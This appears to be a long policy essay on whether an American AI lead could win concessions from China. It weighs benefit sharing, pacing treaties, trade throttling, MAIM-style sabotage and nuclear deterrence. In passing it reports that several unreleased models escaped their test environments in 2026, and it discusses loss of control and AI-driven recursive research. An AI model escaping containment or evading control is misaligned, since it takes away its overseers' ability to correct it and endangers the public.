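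But a small lead also makes the deal harder to reach. A close rival gives up more by stopping, because it has a real chance of overtaking the leader. It may also soon be able to make whatever the leader is offering, which would make the offer less valuable. Dennis and colleagues cite a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing technology can bring a lagging state close enough to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

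### The chips China did not buy

The closest thing to a real test is an American offer to sell China chips. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reports that on 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that American companies could sell high-end AI chips to China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The offer included Nvidia's H200, no longer the company's best chip. Nine months later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the offer an olive branch and said that "the Chinese haven't really taken it up", according to IANS's *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick* (2026). Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) also reported in September that the licensed chips were not selling.

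Chinese companies plainly wanted American computing power, since they were renting it overseas and using smuggled chips. But their government seems to have put independence first. Rhodium Group describes it as trying to forgo American chips to drive self-reliance. This casts serious doubt on any plan to buy China's agreement with technology, because the government would sign the agreement while the companies would get most of the immediate benefit.

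The episode does not show that China would refuse every offer. Washington asked for money, not limits on AI, and it offered only the H200 and comparable chips from other American companies, under licences it could withdraw. Chinese officials had shown more interest in a broader concession. At the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, they wanted export controls lifted, according to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

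The two governments do not appear to have attempted that trade since. Before the September 2026 summit in Washington, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents but kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The summit resulted in a channel for AI incidents, a dialogue on AI planned for November and continued work on tariff cuts (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). None of these involved trading AI benefits for limits on AI.

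### Would rewards invite more demands?

One risk of benefit sharing, according to Justen, is that states expecting large benefits for restraint may first speed up to gain bargaining power. If China can restart its programme after a deal, it can also demand more by threatening to do so whenever the payments come up for renewal. Other countries might start their own programmes in the hope of similar treatment.

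The first danger is probably small for China, because it already has strong commercial and military reasons to build AI quickly and the hope of a payment would add little to them. The incentive would matter more to a country with no frontier programme, although few countries could afford one large enough to be worth buying out.

Repeated demands from China are harder to rule out. The best protection is for the United States to provide benefits gradually, in forms it can withdraw. Justen suggests small, reversible steps, in which China might halt its programme without dismantling it and could restart if the United States broke the agreement. The United States could end China's access to its models just as quickly. Each side could still ask for more, but it would risk losing what it already had. Power sharing removes much of this protection, because the United States cannot take back a model's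 weights once China has them. So the permanence that would make an offer believable to China would also leave the United States more exposed to further demands.

### Technology with military uses

Many of the things a rival would want could also strengthen its armed forces. eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* reports that in January 2026 Amodei likened AI chips for China to nuclear weapons for North Korea. Even defensive technology can be dangerous to share. Better missile defences might weaken a nuclear deterrent, and a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in someone else's. Justen notes that Atoms for Peace may have helped nuclear weapons spread. O'Keefe argues that benefits must be "robust to their defection", meaning that a recipient should not be able to break the agreement and keep the chips or model weights. The Mythos proposal is meant to meet this standard by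 having Anthropic's engineers run the tests, so that Chinese companies get the results but not the model.

Some technology is safe enough to share with almost anyone. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States already gives China data on the positions of objects in space so that satellites do not collide. A second analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), published in July, suggests that Americans would probably want even adversaries to adopt an AI technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

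Safety research is a poor bargaining chip. If the United States would be better off with China using a technique, it has good reason to share it, so a threat to withhold it is not very believable and China has little reason to give up anything to get it. The leader has real bargaining power only when it offers things it would rather keep, such as current models and large amounts of computing power, and the military objection applies fully to these. Supervised access like that in the Mythos proposal is the most promising compromise, though it is worth much less to China than having the model.

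### Opposition at home

An American president would also have to defend making concessions to a rival. Carnegie concluded in a May analysis that any "chips for safety" deal, which would ease export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, "ought to be rejected". FDD, a Washington think tank, called the H200 sale a "pay-to-play scheme", although in that case the money was going to the US government.

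Brundage and Werner thought Trump might manage a deal anyway. He likes making deals, and his administration is less committed to a liberal international order, so it has fewer other quarrels with Beijing to settle first. The H200 offer partly supports their view, because Trump was willing to sell China chips that many in Washington wanted to withhold. But the politics had shifted by the end of 2026. Rhodium Group describes a split between those who want tighter controls and those who want China to stay dependent on American chips, and thinks Washington will most likely never fully commit to either approach. A government in that position would struggle to make a large offer and deliver on it for years.

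Reassurance and shared limits are easier to defend because they do not look like payments. Larger offers are also difficult because most of what Washington would be giving away belongs to American companies. Justen concedes that the government may gain little more than extra tax revenue from AI unless it forms a close partnership with the laboratories. Washington would need an agreement with the companies that own the best models before it could promise China access to them.

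## The case for a deal between near equals, backed by economic pressure

The legal scholar Peter Salib expects China to refuse an agreement that keeps it in second place. If he is right, Washington could propose one in which neither country stays first. Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein wrote an article in October 2026, soon after several unreleased models had escaped their test environments and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower AI development. They argue for a pacing agreement that binds both countries, and they think the United States must be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to get it.

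The plan combines shared limits, as in Brundage and Werner's deal, with pressure, which advocates of a commanding lead also favor. But its pressure is economic, so it does not depend on the United States being able to win a war.

### Why near equals might stop racing

The argument for a deal at parity dates from early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model had persuaded many Americans that China had caught up. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued that the closer a race is, the more sense it makes to call it off. They imagined a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts ten miles away, should probably run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race.

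How close the race must be for both countries to prefer a truce depends on how bad losing is compared with how good winning is. Suppose losing is three times as bad for a country as winning is good, and a truce leaves both countries where they are. Racing then has a negative expected value for any country whose chance of winning is below 75 percent, so both would prefer a truce even if one had a 70 percent chance. If losing were only as bad as winning is good, a country with even a slight edge would want to keep racing. The argument therefore requires both countries to fear losing more than they want to win, as Goldstein and Salib assume.

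Danger from AI itself widens the range. If racing also exposed each country to an expected loss half as large as the prize, a country would prefer to race only if its chance of winning were above 87.5 percent. The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case because a model that escapes control can harm the country that built it.

An AI race, however, has no fixed finish, and the value of a lead may grow faster than the lead itself. In Goldstein and Salib's example, AI that is 5 percent better than a rival's might capture an extra 5 percent of world output, while AI that is 10 percent better might capture an extra 20 percent. They reply that nearly level countries gain little from a small step forward, since the rival can match it, and that racing harder mainly benefits a country already well ahead. This reply is less convincing than the footrace analogy. If AI can speed up its own development,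 a small step could grow into a large lead, and each side would have good reason to take it in secret.

Their remedy in 2025 was close to pure power sharing. An American and a Chinese chief executive would run a joint laboratory, and the two countries would have equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue. The laboratory would have to stay at the frontier, so that both countries got the most powerful systems at the same time. If both were confident that it was the best in the world, each would have less need to monitor the other country's own laboratories.

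The argument assumes that the two countries are nearly equal, so it gets weaker as the American lead grows. With China seven to nine months behind and short of chips, an American president might decide that the United States is already too far ahead for the argument to apply.

A deal that benefits both countries might still need a threat behind it, probably because each would do better still if the other slowed down alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of AI pauses, describes the same problem, in which both countries benefit if both show restraint, but either is exposed if it does so alone. A threat can make refusing the deal less attractive than joining it.

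### A treaty that gives up the American lead

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the most detailed draft of a deal without a leader, and they acknowledge that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They accept that loss because they think superintelligence that nobody can control would plausibly lead to human extinction, whichever country built it.

Their treaty would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The 10²⁴ limit is low, since DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much computation. Countries could keep using existing models and building narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The limit would be the same for everyone, so America's larger stock of chips would no longer let it train better models.

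AI capability would keep growing under a cap on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a training run at the cap could match one that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. They would therefore also ban research into better algorithms, and rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to catch violations. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to AI chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

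The draft includes economic pressure, but mostly against countries other than China and the United States. Reluctant states might be offered security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, or face sanctions for refusing. A country that worked towards superintelligence anyway would face sanctions first and harsher measures later. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States to agree once their leaders understand the danger, but concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. If American leaders became alarmed before China's did, the treaty would need another way to bring China in, which could be a threat to throttle.

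### Economic pressure is still compellence

Restricting trade until China slows its AI laboratories is compellence, because China must change its behaviour to end the restrictions. This does not require military superiority, since one country can damage another's economy without defeating its armed forces. Tariffs are much less likely than a strike on a data centre to bring nuclear retaliation, and they are slow, cumulative and renewable, as Schelling thought compellent pressure should be.

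Washington could restrict chips and overseas data centres, or restrict ordinary trade through tariffs and quotas. Chip restrictions directly affect AI, but the United States already uses them heavily, so it has less left to threaten. Ordinary trade leaves far more room to escalate, but restricting it would cost American shoppers and companies more. The October article's subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, could mean either limits on trade or a swap in which Washington gives up throttling and China accepts pacing.

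On either reading, Washington would need to set a deadline for China to agree to limits and, for the period after that, define a breach that inspectors could detect, such as a training run above the cap. It would also need to tell China exactly what would end the restrictions. A numerical ceiling like the one in the draft treaty would make that easier.

Suppose throttling makes China lose 2 units a month and the United States 1.5, and the agreement is worth 12 to the United States. Washington would then be willing to continue for up to eight months. If China would lose 10 by accepting the agreement, it does better by giving in once it expects the pressure to last more than five months. But if the agreement fixed China in second place and China would lose 20 by accepting it, the pressure would have to last more than ten months, longer than Washington would hold out. The best reason for combining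 economic pressure with an equal deal is that parity reduces what China loses by accepting, so a sanction the United States is willing to sustain is more likely to work.

The trade war of 2025 suggests that economic pressure on China could also do serious harm to the United States. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes how the two countries rapidly escalated their trade and technology restrictions, including Chinese controls on rare earths, and then negotiated to roll them back. By the end of the year, the Trump administration was so worried about upsetting the truce that it did not impose new export controls or sanctions in response to Chinese cyberespionage. Semafor's *The US made three bets on China* describes Xi Jinping as having gained the confidence to retaliate hard against American economic coercion. The trade war was not about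 limits on AI, but a government that would not risk the truce over espionage would need a much stronger motive to risk it over AI training runs.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants AI safety talks kept entirely separate from economic competition. In Thorbecke's view, the talks should show each side enough of the other's fears and precautions that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had already warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China, and tying them to tariffs would seem to confirm that warning. Thorbecke's approach is probably better for exchanging information, but it gives up the economic pressure needed to get limits on AI from a government that does not already want them.

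### Whether Washington already has the leverage

Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, argued in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) that the United States has all the leverage it needs. The article came out in May as Trump met Xi in Beijing, where Beall had recently talked to Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists. They complained in turn about export controls, limits on remote computing and blacklisted companies, then asked to move the conversation from competition to managed risk. Beall wrote that the official talks in Geneva in 2024 had produced nothing "because there was no leverage", but that Washington now controlled inputs China needed to reach the frontier.

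Beall did not want to use this leverage to reach parity, and the essay instead proposes a "competition floor". The United States would tighten export controls and try to win above the floor, while the two governments would cooperate below it on AI weapons and on AI that escapes control. For the summit, Beall asked only for one sentence in a joint statement acknowledging shared risk, and an official on each side with the authority to work on it.

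The complaints are good evidence that American controls hurt, but weaker evidence that China would make concessions to have them lifted. Townhall's essay does not propose lifting the controls in return, so complying would bring China no relief. The floor would depend mainly on shared danger, since a rogue AI from either country threatens both. That danger may be enough to secure a hotline, but it seems unlikely to persuade Chinese laboratories to slow down while American ones accelerate.

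One of Beall's conversations also suggests that China may distrust even an equal deal. When Beall mentioned that the United States and the Soviet Union had spent more than a decade building nuclear coordination, a Chinese counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* finds the same view among leading Chinese military strategists. They have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and have claimed that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Beijing would consider any limit on its AI a form of arms control. Equal limits would ease some of this suspicion, but signing them under sanctions could revive it.

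### How much of a lead this approach needs

An economic threat requires no lead in AI. The United States could restrict trade with a country whose models were better than its own. Whether the threat works depends on how much the restrictions would hurt each economy and how long each government would put up with the harm.

A lead would still help in two ways. The American advantage in chips lets Washington restrict a supply that China cannot easily replace. A lead in models gives the economic pressure time to work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If American laboratories slowed down at the start to show good faith, sanctions would have roughly that long to succeed. If the sanctions took a year, American laboratories would either fall behind or have to keep racing while their government demanded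 restraint from China.

*Agreements Have a Clock* shows that slowing down first also shortens the time the follower later needs to catch up, even if the leader stays ahead during the slowdown. If the leader slows to below the pace of the follower's own research, the follower overtakes it unless the leader finishes first.

The same study considers a deal in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. For such a deal to hold between equally capable countries, the more demanding condition is that a country that broke it would need a long lead to win, at least as long as what the study calls the critical window. If a head start of a few months were decisive, each side would have to fear that the other could gain one in secret, before anyone had time to respond.

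An equal deal is most stable if a short lead brings less power than advocates of a commanding lead believe. If those advocates are right that a short lead brings great power, parity becomes more attractive to the country behind but more dangerous to both, because either could gain so much by cheating. Inspection then matters more than trade, since detecting cheating early gives the other side more time to respond.

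### What the summits of 2026 produced

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, which produced talks and statements of principle but no limits on AI development. At the Beijing summit in May they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They also agreed on a board to help identify areas where China could invest in the United States without a national security review, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

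Hopes for a slowdown were low before the second summit, in Washington. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Officials from both countries did discuss AI during trade consultations that month, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

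The summit produced the narrower kind of cooperation. In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the new talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". The White House told reporters that the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese announcement did not use it. The name is less significant than it sounds, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The dialogue does not commit either side to discussing a ban like the one in the draft treaty.

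On 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. It is unclear whether delegations have held a full session or what they asked of each other. Apart from Washington's earlier proposal for an alert system, what the two sides want is known only in outline. At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said at the meeting that the United States opposed global AI regulation.

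The leaders did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said the next day (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). But neither government has explained how the new pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It also leaves both countries free to train whatever AI models they like.

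American economic policy was inconsistent at the time. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced its rule on overseas data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting, while the administration was divided over chip sales. The rule took effect on the day the leaders met, and Washington does not seem to have offered to relax it in return for limits on Chinese AI. Chips and export controls were still in dispute afterwards, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

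The United States and China were easing restrictions on ordinary trade. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the tariff cuts under discussion in September covered $30 billion worth of goods. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen the two countries agreed to maintain a trade truce due to expire in January. Washington could now make further tariff cuts depend on AI limits. By Baldwin's test, that would be an offer if China did not already expect the cuts.

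But Washington would first have to accept such limits itself. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic and OpenAI paused training on their new models but largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards, and neither adopted a formal pause. A mutual agreement would have to bind them as well as their Chinese competitors. As long as the president opposes that, the United States cannot credibly promise China the equal restraint that the threat of throttling is meant to secure.

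## The case that a growing lead provokes attack

If Washington will not accept equal limits, American companies will keep trying to extend their lead, and China's leaders will have to decide whether to let them. China could attack American AI projects while it still has the chance, rather than wait and negotiate from weakness as advocates of a commanding lead expect. If an attack is likely, Washington cannot peacefully build the lead it would need to force a nuclear power to settle.

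### The trap in racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to expect a war. They accepted two assumptions behind the race without defending them: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about survival. They then asked how a rival with those beliefs would behave.

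Superintelligence would be decisive only if it increased military power very suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own AI. It would also have to take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, which may not be technically possible. A rival that believed superintelligence would do both would expect to lose its deterrent once the American project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei's 2024 essay gave rivals reason to worry by describing an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

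The rival would have to act before the project succeeded. An all-out nuclear attack would lead to the rival's own destruction, but it might gamble on a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, because players in a game about transformative AI know what is at stake, and real leaders may not be sure.

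Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could escape attack and find problems with each. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have less reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but huge data centres and their energy use are hard to conceal. Or China might think it could still win, but it would think so only if the race were so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

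The American lead disappears if Chinese spies can copy the work, but security good enough to stop them gives China more reason to attack. Moving the work to a few secure sites also makes an attack easier, because China has fewer targets to hit.

If superintelligence would not be decisive, racing to build it is less dangerous but also less beneficial, because other states would develop and adopt their own AI and stay roughly level in military power.

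This dilemma leaves out leads that are useful but not decisive. China might tolerate a lead that gave Washington only what Anthropic wants, which is leverage over trade and AI governance. The argument is much stronger against Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on China seeing that it has lost.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same, so even inspection that is far from perfect could be enough. But this result depends on the low payoff for racing alone, which they base on the risks of war, of losing control of the AI, and of giving too much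 power to whoever runs the project. If racing alone were worth 9, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. If it were worth more than 10, a state would always do better by racing.

### Deterring the leader by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that this danger could be a source of stability. One state's superintelligence would threaten the others whether or not that state could control it, they wrote, so the others would sabotage the project before it was complete. If every state expected sabotage, none would dare to try for dominance. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

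States would start by spying and covertly interfering with training runs. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The clearest trigger would be what the strategy calls an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AIs develops the next generation of AI without human researchers.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on the threat of stopping an AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

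Under MAIM, the state that is behind in AI makes the demands, whereas in Anthropic's plan the leader does. The trailing state needs spies, hackers and missiles rather than better AI, and a larger American lead gives China more reason to use them. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leader's models.

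Demanding that a rival stop a recursion already under way would be compellence, which is harder than deterring the rival from starting one. The difference matters more now than in early 2025 because laboratories have since handed more of their research to AI.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the research organisation RAND. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and reply that a bid for total dominance is the real coercion and sabotage is self-defence. That reply might affect how other countries judged an attack, but it would not make the threat easier to carry out. China would still have to convince Washington that if American laboratories stopped, Chinese ones would too.

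### Would China see the danger in time?

Whether China would attack depends on what its leaders believe. Let *p* be the chance they see that the American lead ends with the United States dominating China, *D* the loss if it does, *s* the chance they see that an attack prevents this, and *C* the expected loss from attacking, including from retaliation. Attacking makes sense only if *s* × *p* × *D* is greater than *C*. If *D* is 100 and both chances are 50 percent, China would accept an expected loss of up to 25 from attacking. If its leaders put the chance of domination at only 10 percent, they would accept no more than 5.

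Critics of MAIM have good reason to think *p* is low. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments treat training AI as a normal activity and missile strikes on data centres as unthinkable. China would need great confidence in an untested theory to abandon that view. In a later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. China might also not notice in time if AI advanced too fast, and the United States might never become dominant if it advanced too slowly.

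Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on their rivals' technology anyway, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to AI's importance as American ones. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. But alert analysts still have to convince their leaders. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper by RAND's Michael Mazarr, cites reports that Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a moment of profound disadvantage, and generally expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

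This scepticism makes an attack less likely, but it also weakens American leverage. Washington can't get concessions from a commanding lead unless Beijing believes in it, and that belief would give Beijing a reason to strike. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) describes a similar problem for AI experts, who have to decide how much to tell policymakers about powerful AI when RAND's research suggests that believing in it could make war more likely.

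### Would sabotage work?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sabotage would probably slow AI development without stopping it. If someone corrupts a training run, developers can return to a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises simulating an AI race, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept making progress. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher also wonder whether a state could sustain sabotage, because each attack uses up a method and prompts the other side to improve its defences.

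Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Rehman and colleagues add that the threat of sabotage may give a state little reason to stop its AI programme, because it would lose about as much by stopping as it would if the sabotage succeeded.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are large, hot and hard to put underground, and that security at most laboratories is lax. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money away from research, so even the threat of sabotage could slow a project down.

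A delay would also matter more than MIRI suggests. Losing six months would erase most of an American lead of seven to nine months, provided China kept advancing and the United States did not sabotage Chinese projects in return. Sabotage is much less useful against a lead of several years, although China would fear such a lead most.

### Would leaders take the risk?

Sabotage also invites retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, in which the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

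Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, which is some reason to doubt that a growing AI lead would provoke an attack. Barnett and Scher list three examples of sabotage against weapons programmes. Two of the targets, Nazi Germany and Iran, had no nuclear weapons. The third, North Korea, did, and the United States used cyberattacks against it. These cases suggest that covert sabotage of a nuclear power is possible, but they give little reason to think China would bomb American data centres.

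*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three ways that competition over human-level AI might lead to preventive war and judges the probability low. It also finds that war is more likely to start as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on such AI than to prevent one. The greater danger may therefore come from a leader attacking to stop others from catching up.

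Delaney is less reassuring about attacks short of war. He puts the chance that China comes to expect near-total disempowerment at about 70 percent, the chance that it then delays American AI by at least six months at 60 percent, and the chance that Washington then backs down at 60 percent. Together, these imply about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as predicted. The first two figures alone imply a 42 percent chance of serious Chinese sabotage, including a 17 percent chance of sabotage after which the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and they cover cyberattacks as well as missiles, so they do not contradict Burdette and Demelash's low estimate for war.

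### A lead with no clear line

China would also have to decide when to act. MIRI warns about "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify an attack, as do Wildeford and Delaney. American laboratories could automate a little more of their research each month, with no single moment when human-led work became recursive self-improvement. Mazarr thinks progress will be uneven as well as gradual, because laboratory tests and manufacturing will slow some uses of AI more than others. If so, no single advance would let one country dominate the other.

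Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with one. China could also begin with small acts of sabotage to warn Washington that it was nearing China's limit. That would reduce misunderstandings only if American leaders knew who was responsible and what China wanted them to stop. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues feared that each country would watch the other so anxiously that they would end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

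Gradual progress would make an attack less likely but also make a lead less valuable, as Katzke and Futerman argued. The important disagreement is whether AI research could speed up so much that a few months' lead became a huge gap in capability. If so, China might have to respond within months to a lead that had seemed tolerable for years. Barnett and Scher think deterrence by sabotage is stable only if states can detect and stop a dangerous project faster than a rival can finish it in secret.

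This disagreement also affects how the United States should protect its data centres. Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend them so that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja would avoid hardening that a rival might see as a drastic escalation, because MAIM depends on mutual vulnerability. Mazarr's advice seems safer if American progress is gradual, but if a sudden leap is possible, hiding the data centres could convince China that the leap had begun.

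### An offer to make the lead tolerable

If a growing lead could provoke attack, the United States may have to offer China something just to keep its current lead. Suppose the United States provides benefits worth *B* that it would withdraw after an attack. China would then attack only if *s* × *p* × *D* were greater than *C* + *B*. If *s* × *p* × *D* were 25 and *C* were 20, benefits worth slightly more than 5 would be enough to prevent an attack.

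But if China's leaders feared for the survival of their state, *D* might be 400 instead of 100. The left side would then be 100, and the benefits would have to be worth 80. Reducing the fear would probably be easier than providing benefits that large. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a rival will probably be unsure whether AI can bring dominance and whether the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival, so even partial reassurance could prevent an attack.

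Power sharing could also reduce the fear, because it narrows the gap. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, defending MAIM, suggests that stealing a model's weights is arguably sabotage, because it also narrows the gap. By the same reasoning, sharing a model would give China some of what it might otherwise get through theft or attack. Ordinary benefit sharing would give China something to lose but leave it just as far behind.

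A shared limit on AI might work better than either. Delaney argues that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. MIRI's essay calls for research on combining threats with inducements and assurances about sharing benefits, and Barnett and Scher raise benefit sharing as a possible route from mutual sabotage to a verified agreement. Neither of these two proposals specifies what the offer would contain.

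American politics could make a settlement hard once China had started issuing threats. Wildeford and Delaney warn that opponents could portray it as giving in to blackmail, though Delaney suggests that Washington could say it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. That would be easier to say before any sabotage.

On this view, a lead can be too large to be useful as well as too small. It has to be large enough that China wants what the United States can offer, but small enough that China does not fear for its survival. Judging by the Chinese views that Mazarr describes, today's lead of seven to nine months seems to be below the upper limit. A lead of two or three years might exceed it, especially if AI were building its own successors. In that case, the United States would have to persuade a government that was already considering an attack to accept its offer.

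## Could an AI lead remove the threat of nuclear retaliation?

The strongest hopes and fears about an American AI lead assume that AI could one day protect the United States from Chinese nuclear weapons. If it can't, American cities will stay exposed however good American AI becomes, and that will limit what Washington can safely demand.

A state keeps its second-strike capability as long as some of its weapons would survive an attack, someone could still order their launch, and enough of them would get through. It does not need as many weapons as its rival. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways to defeat this capability. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal before launch, which strategists call a "splendid first strike", disable the networks that carry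 launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the victim fired back. None of these is likely to work perfectly alone, so a serious plan would probably combine them.

### What an attacker would have to destroy

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues consider it impossible for even a large nuclear power to prevent some retaliation by China, which can spread launchers through tunnels across a vast mountainous area. A surprise attack might look feasible because China is thought to store nearly all its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, but the researchers expect any nuclear attack on China to follow a period of tension, which would give its forces time to arm the missiles.

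Missile silos are the easiest targets to find because they show up in satellite images, but a rival might launch the missiles before an attack arrived. The Pentagon believes that China intends to adopt launch on warning, which means firing before incoming warheads land, and that China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025.

Mobile launchers are large trucks that can hide under bridges, under netting or in tunnels. Submarines are even harder to find, because seawater blocks radar and the oceans are noisy. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. An attacker would have to find every submarine on patrol and track it until the attack.

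Cutting off launch orders might not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead. The attacker would also have to strike all its targets almost at once, because the first explosion would alert any surviving forces.

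### If twelve warheads survive

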